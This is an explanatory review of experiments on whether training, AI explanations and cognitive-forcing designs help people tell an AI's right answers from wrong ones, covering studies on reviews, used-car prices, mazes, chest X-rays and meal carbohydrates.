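If she can only choose between the AI's answer and her own, she does best to ignore what she has learned about where the AI fails. The exam experiment offered only those two options, so even excellent training could have left team accuracy unchanged. The assembly-line game avoided this problem by including a button that always gave the right answer. Outside the laboratory, people can often look something up, ask a colleague or leave a question open, and knowing where the AI fails helps them decide when to do so.

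How well participants predict the AI's errors is therefore a better test of whether the training taught them anything, but the study measured this imperfectly. Participants said whether they would *use* the AI, and someone who couldn't answer a question herself might sensibly use an AI that she expected to fail.

The measure also conflicts with the threshold for teaching a pattern. At an error ratio of 0.5, the AI is right on two thirds of the group. A participant who predicted failure on every question in the group would be wrong twice as often as right, and one who had never heard of the pattern and always predicted success would score higher. Predicting failure for a whole group is more accurate than predicting success only when the error ratio is above 1. It would be fairer to ask participants how likely the AI is to be right, and check whether they give lower figures for the groups where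 it is weaker.

People can predict an algorithm's behaviour well without having learned the right pattern. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of the behaviour correctly with a mental model that had little or nothing to do with the algorithm's objective.

Team accuracy remains the better test of whether training is worth an organisation's time, as long as users in the experiment have the same alternatives as users at work. For example, an experiment could let participants pay a small fee for a verified answer. Participants who had learned the failure pattern would buy answers in the group of questions where the AI is weak, and their earnings would show whether the pattern was worth learning.

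### Training with newer models

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so lessons about the subjects it was weak in are no longer useful. No 2026 study seems to have taught people a current model's failure patterns. Researchers have instead tested broader kinds of training.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, who used Microsoft Copilot. Some learned to treat the AI as a "thought partner" and others received standard training in its features. The study measured the quality of their documents, as graded by a language model, and the employees' own reports and beliefs. These measures can show whether people work better with an assistant, but not whether they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

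*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) comes closer in design. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, first alone and then after discussing them with GPT-4o. They did two tasks before a lesson in AI literacy and two different ones after it, and 28 of them formed a control group. A test of failure patterns could use the same structure, with new questions in the second round so that participants would have to recognise the pattern in unfamiliar cases.

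## Explanations that raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike

An explanation that comes with each answer requires less of users than training does, because they don't have to remember a failure pattern or recognise the cases that fit it. They only have to notice when the reasons they read make no sense. But if the reasons for wrong answers look as good as the reasons for right ones, users who find them convincing will accept more of both.

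### Why a more accurate AI hides the problem

By 2021, a number of experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, went back over eight of them and noticed that the AI alone had always done better than the people it advised, and better than the people and the AI together. Four of the eight measured accuracy. Two of those four used fake hotel reviews and had similar results, so the table gives only one of them:

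| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In such a setting, an explanation can raise team accuracy just by being persuasive. On the hotel reviews, someone who took the AI's answer on a random 65% and used her own on the rest would score 74.4%, almost the same as the real teams. If an explanation persuaded her to take the AI's answer on 75%, her score would rise by 3.6 points, although she would still be choosing those reviews at random.

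Accepting more of the AI's answers, right and wrong alike, doesn't improve accuracy when the person and the AI are equally accurate. If both are right 84% of the time, any random mixture of their answers will also be right 84% of the time. To do better, the person has to accept the AI's answers where only the AI is right and keep their own where only they are right. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They also point out that people who are much less accurate than the AI have less to contribute, because they may make all of its mistakes and more.

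### Beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions

Each participant did one of three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive or negative, deciding the same for book reviews, or answering multiple-choice questions from the LSAT. In pilot studies, people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions. The researchers chose 50 reviews of each kind on which their AI was right 84% of the time, and 20 LSAT questions on which it was right 65% of the time. The AI was a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and was called "Marvin" on screen, the same name as the adviser in the assembly-line game.

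The studies involved 1,626 crowd workers, about 100 per condition. After each answer, they learned whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned 5 cents per correct answer, plus a bonus for scoring above 90%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so workers who accepted all its answers could not earn the bonus.

Some participants worked alone. Others saw Marvin's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups saw both of these and an explanation, which came in several forms:

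- A one-sided explanation supported only the AI's answer. On a review, it highlighted the words that counted most towards that answer.
- A two-sided explanation also highlighted the words that counted against it, in another colour. On the LSAT, it gave an argument for each of the AI's two most likely answers.
- An adaptive explanation was one-sided when the AI's confidence was above a threshold and two-sided when it was below.

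For the reviews, a program called LIME estimated how much each word contributed to the AI's answer. Poor highlighting had confused people in the pilot, so one of the researchers also picked out convincing phrases by hand for a separate group.

The researchers wrote the explanations for the LSAT questions themselves because no program could write decent ones. They shortened a preparation book's explanations of the right answers, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at about the same length. Participants could therefore recognise a bad recommendation only by finding the flaw in its logic. This is a hard test of explanations, though perhaps a fair one for language models, which can also write fluent arguments for wrong answers.

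### Better on right advice, worse on wrong advice

On all three tasks, every group that had the AI's help scored higher than both the AI and the people working alone, so the teams achieved complementary performance. Explanations added nothing measurable to this. The beer reviews gave these scores:

| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| Person with AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
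| The same, plus a one-sided explanation | 88% |

The one-point difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Because the scores were so closely bunched, the data also rule out a gain of more than about half a point. On the book reviews and the LSAT, participants with the AI's answer and confidence did better than people working alone, by a relative 2.2% and 20.1%, and one-sided explanations again made no significant difference.

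The effect of explanations appears when the results are split by whether the AI was right. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, participants who saw one-sided explanations did better than the confidence-only group when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. In a yes/no task such as the beer reviews, this means they accepted the AI's advice more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

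Overall accuracy can hide a large increase in over-reliance. Marvin was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on eight, so a one-point rise in the percentage of right advice people accept adds 0.84 points to team accuracy, while the same rise for wrong advice subtracts only 0.16. If an explanation raised acceptance of right advice by 2 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 10, team accuracy would barely change.

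Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, but this was true of only two of their three tasks. On the third, which used book reviews, participants who saw one-sided explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong than those who saw only its confidence. The researchers suggest that the AI's mistakes there were mostly on reviews that people found easy, so participants noticed them and learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the book-review participants said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on the beer reviews and 11% on the LSAT.

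### Why arguing both sides did not help

The adaptive explanations were meant to look different when the AI was likely to be wrong. The threshold for each set of reviews was the AI's median confidence, which was about 89%. The AI got 24 of the 25 reviews above the threshold right and 18 of the 25 below it, so the two-sided version appeared on seven of its eight errors.

Participants agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, as intended, but their accuracy was no higher on any task than with the confidence figure alone. Explanations with hand-picked phrases did no better than those from LIME.

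Bansal and colleagues think that participants needed more than a reason for doubt, since they also had to find the right answer themselves. Another likely reason is that the confidence figure had already told them most of what the adaptive explanation could. Suppose a participant accepted every answer above the threshold and used her own judgement below it, where she was right 82% of the time. She would score 89%, which is what the confidence-only group averaged. (The reviews below the threshold may have been harder for people too, so this is only a rough guide to what was possible.)

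The written comments also suggest that few people used explanations to check the AI's reasoning, as researchers hope they will. The researchers coded comments from roughly 330 participants who had seen explanations. Of these, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 said they used them to read faster. One participant became cautious, as designers would want, after noticing that the AI sometimes focused on the wrong points.

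People still liked some of the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the adaptive explanations with hand-picked phrases found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. But the two groups were about equally accurate, so a designer who relied on the survey would have chosen the more elaborate display without improving accuracy.

The layout may have contributed to the problem. Participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and on the reviews its highlighting lay directly on the text they had to judge. A reader drawn to a highlighted opening sentence can miss the negative ending. Bansal and colleagues suggest showing the advice only after the user has answered, though this takes longer. They also caution that their tasks needed no expertise, so the results may not apply to doctors.

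### Used cars and a more capable AI

RoBERTa is long out of date, and highlighted words explain little. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues (November 2026) instead used advice from GPT-5.1, which wrote its reasons in full sentences. The 240 participants were German speakers with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. They looked at photographs and specifications in 16 listings and decided whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers.

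The researchers had GPT-5.1 judge each car's price three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from all the information together. All participants saw the last judgement as advice. The researchers independently varied whether participants also saw the two separate judgements and whether they saw written explanations. This 2 × 2 design gave four groups of 60 and allowed the researchers to estimate the effect of each addition and check whether one works better when the other is present.

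They also kept the AI's accuracy the same whether or not its separate verdicts agreed. The verdicts agreed on half of the 64 cars in the pool and disagreed on the other half, and the final advice was right for exactly 75% of each half. In ordinary use, an AI may well be wrong more often when its parts disagree. If participants then rejected more advice about those cars, it would be hard to tell whether they were reacting to the visible disagreement or to worse advice. With accuracy held at 75%, agreement contained no information about whether the advice was right, so any reaction to it had to come from the display.

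| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Advice and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| All of these | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues measure appropriate reliance as the share of final decisions that were correct, which in a yes/no task is the same as team accuracy. Explanations and separate verdicts each seem to raise this share, and the two together seem to raise it most. The effect of explanations narrowly passed the preregistered test (one-sided p = 0.025), but the effect of separate verdicts did not (p = 0.074). There was also no significant evidence that the two worked better in combination (p = 0.30), although the group that saw both additions scored significantly higher than the group that saw only the advice.

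Even so, all four groups scored well below the AI's 75%, which they could have matched by accepting everything.

The separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice by about 5 percentage points (p = 0.004) and of wrong advice by about 6 (p = 0.04). Explanations also raised acceptance of right advice by about 5 points (p = 0.007), while acceptance of wrong advice rose by about 2 points, which could be due to chance. Explanations may therefore have helped participants tell right advice from wrong a little, but their effects on the two did not differ significantly.

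### How accuracy can rise while error detection does not

Mishra and colleagues compared the groups by plotting each one on a graph. The x-axis is the share of right advice that participants accepted, and the y-axis is the share of wrong advice that they rejected. A group that gets better at telling right advice from wrong moves towards the top right.

Suppose that participants accept more of everything, without being any more selective. If acceptance of right advice rises by 10 points, acceptance of wrong advice also rises by 10, so rejection of wrong advice falls by 10. The group moves right and down by equal amounts:

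slope = −10 / 10 = −1

What this does to team accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. At 75%,

team accuracy = 0.75x + 0.25y

Accuracy stays the same when a loss in the second term offsets any gain in the first. If x rises by 1 point, accuracy gains 0.75 points, so y must fall by 3 points to offset this. Lines of constant accuracy therefore have a slope of −3, or −p / (1 − p) for an AI that is right with frequency p.

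A group that moves along a slope of −1 gains more from accepting right advice than it loses from accepting wrong advice. Its accuracy therefore rises by half a point for every extra point of acceptance (0.75 − 0.25), although its members are no better at detecting errors.

Between the group that saw only the advice and the group that saw everything, x rose from 67.8% to 77.4% and y fell from 43.8% to 35.4%:

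slope = (35.4 − 43.8) / (77.4 − 67.8) = −0.88

This is close to −1 and far from −3. If acceptance of wrong advice had also risen by 9.6 points, accuracy would have risen by 4.8 points. It rose by 5.1, so blind acceptance could account for nearly all of the improvement.

The figure of −0.88 is imprecise because each group judged only 240 pieces of wrong advice. Sampling error alone means that the true fall in rejections of wrong advice could be anywhere from zero to about 17 points. If it was zero, the higher acceptance of right advice would be a real improvement in selectivity.

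The benchmark of −1 is also only one way to model blind acceptance. Suppose participants had instead accepted a random share of the advice they would otherwise have rejected. They initially rejected 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the right advice, so they would have lost more good rejections than bad ones, giving a slope of about −1.4. Compared with that slope, −0.88 looks like a slight gain in selectivity. The experiment gives no good evidence that the richer display helped people find errors, but it can't rule out a small benefit.

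### Agreement as a persuasive cue

The separate verdicts changed behaviour only when they agreed with each other.

| | Verdicts hidden | Verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: right advice accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: wrong advice accepted | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Verdicts disagree: right advice accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagree: wrong advice accepted | 53.8% | 53.3% |

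Seeing agreement made participants accept more of the advice, including three quarters of the wrong advice, and seeing disagreement made no difference. Mishra and colleagues had predicted that participants would benefit most from seeing a conflict.

The participants' reaction to agreement is reasonable as a rule of thumb. If two independent appraisers are each right 75% of the time, an answer they agree on is right 90% of the time. But these verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice, and the researchers had picked the cars so that verdicts that agreed were no more likely to be right. Participants didn't know this and got no feedback that would have revealed it. The experiment therefore shows that people treat agreement as confirmation without being told that it is, though agreement could still be informative in a real product.

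It is harder to explain why disagreement had no effect. Participants could see that the photographs and the specifications pointed in different directions, but nothing on the screen told them whether this was a reason to doubt the final advice. The explanations didn't help, because each one argued for its own verdict without addressing the conflict. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they disagree, and telling users what a disagreement means for the AI's reliability. A developer would first have to measure whether disagreements predict errors in that system. (Contradictions inside a single chatbot answer may work better as a warning, because they seem to put people off wrong answers in particular.)

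### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, usually after converting them to a common scale. One such scale is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI's help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone where the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI where the AI was better (g = −0.54).

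Explanations made no detectable difference to either comparison. Teams with explanations averaged −0.25 relative to the better of the two partners, and teams without them averaged −0.21, with confidence intervals that overlap almost completely. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

The result does not fully support that advice. An average near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help in some tasks and harm in others. It could also mean that they increased acceptance of right and wrong AI advice by amounts that roughly cancelled out, as on the beer reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on other features of an experiment, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

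According to Mishra and colleagues, a 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and others also found that AI assistance improved performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions didn't improve it further. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports the same pattern in an experiment that compared people working without AI, with its predictions, and with both predictions and explanations. But *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* notes that explanations led to over-reliance in some studies and under-reliance in others.

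*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) groups earlier experiments by outcome. In one group, explanations made people more accurate than those who saw only the AI's recommendations, but it is unclear whether the explanations improved people's decisions or persuaded them to trust the AI blindly. In another, smaller group, explanations sometimes led to complementary performance. So the null result in the pooled data does not hold for explanations in general.

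The most recent pooled evidence is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Unlike in the earlier analysis, gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

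Explanations may increase people's gain over working alone by making them accept more of the AI's answers, right and wrong alike. When the AI is the stronger partner, anything that raises acceptance will increase that gain. The 2026 analysis reports no matching effect of explanations when the human-AI team is compared with whichever partner does better alone, a comparison in which blind acceptance can't produce a gain. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that comparison, because most experiments never measured the AI alone.

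The finding is also exploratory, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. The studies with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and extraction of figures, and the human checks covered 30 papers at each stage. A second AI model found no wrong figures in its own sample of 30 papers, but the researchers call for larger independent audits.

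### When more acceptance is a real gain

Extra acceptance can still help users. Participants in the car experiment rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two thirds of the advice they rejected was right. When they overruled the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Overruling it less often would therefore have helped them on average, and Mishra and colleagues accept that designers may want to encourage acceptance when the AI is more reliable than its users.

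On a yes/no task, persuading people to accept some of the advice they now reject raises accuracy if more than half of that advice is right. This was true for the car buyers but may not be for an expert. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of her patients, an AI is right about 75%, their mistakes are unrelated, and she always keeps her own answer. In 100 cases, she rejects about 7.5 right recommendations and 22.5 wrong ones. An explanation that persuaded her to accept a random few of those recommendations would replace a right answer with a wrong one three times out of four.

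The harm each kind of error does matters as well as the number of errors. With the fullest display, participants accepted about 72 more pieces of right advice per 1,000 decisions than with the plainest one, but also about 21 more pieces of wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice does more than about three and a half times as much damage as rejecting right advice, the fullest display did more harm than good, even though accuracy rose by 5 points. In medicine, accepting advice that misses a tumour could easily do that much damage.

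The defence also doesn't explain why a person should be involved, since the AI alone would have done better on the cars than any of the groups. Organisations usually keep a person involved to catch the AI's errors. In the car experiment, participants who saw the fullest display caught 35% of those errors, compared with 44% for those who saw only the AI's advice. That difference could be due to chance, but a designer who wants people to catch errors would need the fuller display to increase the share they catch.

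Mishra and colleagues suspect that the verdicts and explanations they added both failed because these described how the AI had arrived at its advice but gave participants no further evidence about the car to check that advice against. Other researchers have used mazes and medical images to test explanations that do allow such a check.

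## Explanations that let users check the answer: mazes and medical images

Suppose an AI recommends one of four exits from a maze. If it also draws its route, anyone can check whether the route goes through a wall. An explanation like this has the best chance of reducing over-reliance, because users can catch an error without solving the maze themselves.

### Following the AI's route

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that used such mazes with 731 US participants. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored without help in pilot tests. In most of the experiments, participants practised with feedback and then judged about 15 or 30 mazes without it. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's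 wrong answers that participants accepted. Someone who picked exits at random would match a quarter of those wrong answers.

The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Some participants saw only the AI's chosen exit. Others also saw its route, either as a coloured line on the maze or as written directions ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. In one experiment, the researchers also varied the bonus for a correct answer.

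| Comparison | Mazes | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured line or no explanation | Easy | No clear difference |
| Coloured line or no explanation | Medium | No clear difference |
| Coloured line or no explanation | Hard | Lower with the line |
| Coloured line or written directions | Medium and hard | Lower with the line |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent | Hard | Lower with 50 cents |

On hard mazes, the line cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer to about a sixth, assuming the published estimates are in log-odds, as they appear to be. A participant who would accept 60% of wrong answers without the line would accept about 21% with it. The line reduced over-reliance again in the bonus experiment, which had 114 new participants.

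In an exploratory analysis, participants who saw the line also got more hard mazes right than those who saw only the AI's exit, which suggests that they weren't just rejecting more of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong.

The evidence that the line makes no difference on easy mazes is weak. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted no difference and count the prediction as confirmed, but the interval around their estimate is so wide that the line could have multiplied the odds of over-reliance by five or divided them by nearly nine. On medium mazes, they predicted a reduction in over-reliance but didn't find a clear one. The estimated benefit grew with each step in difficulty, as they expected.

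The written directions were no better than no explanation at any difficulty. They described the same kind of route as the line, but participants had to match each word to a square on the grid. (The researchers recruited the group with written directions separately, so this comparison isn't fully randomised.)

In a small follow-up on hard mazes, the researchers made the errors more obvious. For 16 people, the line stopped where it hit a wall, and for another 15, it turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the second group accepted a wrong answer, but each person saw only about three wrong answers, so the true acceptance rate could still be several per cent. It is also unclear how a real system could use this idea, because a system that can detect its own illegal moves should look for another route instead of colouring them blue.

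### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results with a cost-benefit account. Users weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, and accept it unchecked if the effort is too great. Their account can be written as an inequality. A user checks if

q × d × V > C

Here q is the user's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, and d is the chance that checking will lead her to the right answer if the AI is wrong. V is how much more she values a right answer than a wrong one, and C is the extra effort of checking the AI's answer rather than accepting it.

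Suppose a user earns 50 cents for each correct maze, thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and would correct 90% of its errors by checking. Checking is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9 cents to her. If she values her time at 20 cents a minute, the pay rate in most of the experiments, she should check whenever it takes less than 27 seconds. The times in this table are invented.

| Way of checking | Time | Cost | Worth doing for 9 cents? |
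|---|---|---|---|
| Solve an easy maze | 12 seconds | 4 cents | Yes |
| Follow a line through an easy maze | 6 seconds | 2 cents | Yes |
| Solve a hard maze | 2 minutes | 40 cents | No |
| Follow a line through a hard maze | 24 seconds | 8 cents | Yes |
| Follow written directions through a hard maze | 3 minutes | 60 cents | No |

On the easy maze, she checks with or without the line, so the line doesn't change her decision. On the hard maze, she checks only if she has the line. If the bonus falls to 1 cent, checking is worth less than a fifth of a cent, and she accepts every answer without checking.

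The account may also explain why explanations have so often failed elsewhere. Checking a written argument for an answer to a reading question can take as long as answering the question. If an AI explains its calorie estimate for a meal by listing the calories in each ingredient, the user still has to judge every ingredient.

In their last experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. Participants could do a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits, or with an explanation as well for fewer. The lower offer started at 50 credits and changed after each choice, to find the amount at which the participant had no preference. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for the line on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions. These sums are tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents. They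 show that people would pay to make the task easier, which isn't quite the same as paying to catch errors.

Money alone can't explain the results, because participants in the first three experiments earned a flat fee, making V zero in cash terms, and still rejected some wrong answers. They may have enjoyed the mazes or wanted to do well. But if V can include such motives, almost any behaviour can be made to fit the inequality afterwards. The account correctly predicted most of the differences between conditions, which is better evidence for it.

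Accepting a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone chose not to check. They may have searched a 50 × 50 maze, got lost and accepted the AI's exit, which would reflect a low d rather than a high C. The bonus experiment suggests that choice plays some part, because participants accepted fewer wrong answers on equally hard mazes when more money was at stake.

The inequality implies that checking is worth less when the AI is more accurate. If the user thinks the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, checking is worth 0.9 cents, and even following a line isn't worth the effort. She would then accept nearly all of the AI's remaining errors, which would be the right choice given her goals. Explanations would reduce over-reliance on a very accurate system only if checking were almost effortless or mistakes had very serious consequences.

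### Why most explanations don't allow checking

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let users verify the answer. An explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer. A person might solve a problem by intuition and construct the argument later, and others could still check the argument.

They compare such explanations to certificates in computer science. It can take a very long time to find out whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by going through the links once.

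If a user can check every answer perfectly, she accepts the AI's right answers and solves the remaining cases herself. For an AI that is right with frequency p and a person who is right with frequency h,

team accuracy = p + (1 − p) × h

Even a poor AI can then be useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. With the figures from the maze experiments, the formula gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.835 = 96.7%. That is an upper limit, because it assumes the person never misjudges a route and does as well on the mazes the AI gets wrong as on the rest.

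Most explanations don't let users check the answer this way. For example, an AI might call a film review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it may still be negative overall. The user can't tell without reading the rest, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 earlier results. They think the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not show it, and in the remaining three, people also achieved it without explanations. This supports their argument, but they decided which explanations allowed checking, presumably knowing how the experiments had turned out. For instance, two experiments used written arguments to help people answer multiple-choice questions about long texts, and Fok and Weld count only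 the interactive version, which succeeded, as allowing checking.

The table also lists the maze experiments as showing complementary performance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a gain over participants who saw only the AI's answer, which is a different comparison.

The maze results support a modified version of Fok and Weld's argument. Written directions let participants fully verify the AI's answer but didn't help them, so an explanation has to make checking easy, not just possible. Fok and Weld largely accept this. They describe verifiability as a matter of degree, and expect that a line covering 90% of the route would still help because it would save most of the work.

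They also point out that even a maze allows only one-sided checking. A legal route proves that an exit can be reached, but a route through a wall doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable, since there may be another way, and it doesn't show which exit is right. This caused little trouble in the experiments because every right answer came with a legal route and every wrong answer with an illegal one. A real AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, which may lead the user to reject the right answer.

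For some decisions, no explanation could prove that the AI's answer is right. For example, nothing in a defendant's file settles whether they will reoffend. Fok and Weld think explanations in medicine also rarely let doctors verify a diagnosis, though they might reveal a serious flaw. If an AI that looks for lung cancer highlights something outside the lung, the doctor has a good reason to doubt its answer.

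### Chest X-rays and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice such flaws. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each description included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

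The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, then six with an AI's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of those six patients, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. According to MDedge, a ninth case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

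Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one of the built-in errors, in which the model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps, which mark the parts of an X-ray that influenced the prediction. They could show that the model was relying on irrelevant signs, such as the low bone density common in older patients.

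| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about four times as much as the standard model raised it. Heatmaps reduced that loss by about 2 points, but the difference wasn't significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations didn't mitigate the harm. That is a little stronger than the data allow, because the interval includes a reduction of 7 points, more than half of the loss. Even with a reduction that large, clinicians would have done worse than with no AI.

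The heatmaps don't seem to have made clinicians accept more of the biased advice either, whereas explanations led people to accept more wrong answers on the beer reviews and law-school questions.

The published averages also give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. Without heatmaps, the gains from the standard model and the losses from a biased one cancel out when about 20% of patients get biased predictions (0.8 × 2.9 is about equal to 0.2 × 11.3). With heatmaps, they cancel out at about 33%. Both figures are imprecise, but they show that the number of patients an error affects matters, as well as the system's accuracy for everyone else.

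### Why a simple rule stayed hidden

The rule "wrong about pneumonia in patients over 80" is as short as any in the assembly-line game, and it depends on age, which doctors routinely consider. But the clinicians had far less chance to learn their AI's rule than the game's players did. The players got up to 150 rounds and saw the result of each choice, while each clinician saw only three biased predictions, in a study designed to test whether the heatmap alone would alert them to the bias.

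Clinicians also had to do most of the reasoning about the heatmap themselves. They would have to notice that it marked bone, connect bone density to age, and then suspect that the model was using age as a shortcut for diagnosing pneumonia. Many had no reason to look for such a shortcut, since 66.7% didn't know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

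The wrong advice was also plausible. An 80-year-old with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia, even if the model has a bad reason for predicting it. A clinician who noticed the bad reason from the heatmap would still have to make the diagnosis from the symptoms, tests and image, and clinicians working alone were wrong in 27% of their assessments. In the inequality, the heatmap might raise her estimate of q, the chance that the AI is wrong, but it does little to lower C.

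In real care, V is far higher than in a survey about patients on a screen, so clinicians might check more carefully, but they also have less time. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians said they had no time for explanations of individual predictions and instead wanted evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

Telling clinicians that the model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80 would be a more direct remedy. A third group given this warning instead of a heatmap would have shown whether clinicians could use the information. But a hospital can only give the warning if someone has already found the bias, while heatmaps are supposed to help with biases that nobody knows about.

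### Other clinical evidence

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions. Adding a map of the areas that influenced each prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. The surgeons completed the three conditions in sequence, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the maps helped the surgeons catch the AI's errors.

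The same review rates only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 118 people compared several kinds of explanation. They gave the best ratings for understanding, trust and satisfaction to counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. The participants weren't medical experts, and their ratings are weak evidence of whether they could spot a wrong diagnosis.

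Some experiments can't detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and recommend testing wrong advice as well.

### Making users think before they see the advice

If people skip checking to avoid the effort, designers can try to make them think before they accept an answer. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. In hospitals, these measures include checklists and a pause before a diagnosis.

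Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 workers on Mechanical Turk. They looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a substitute that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

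With the ordinary displays, participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion, the ingredients it had recognised, and the carbohydrate savings and similarity in flavour for each replacement. With the forcing designs, they had to do one of the following:

- click a button to see the advice
- answer first, then see the advice and decide whether to change their answer
- wait 30 seconds for the advice.

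The table combines the three forcing designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another.

| | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
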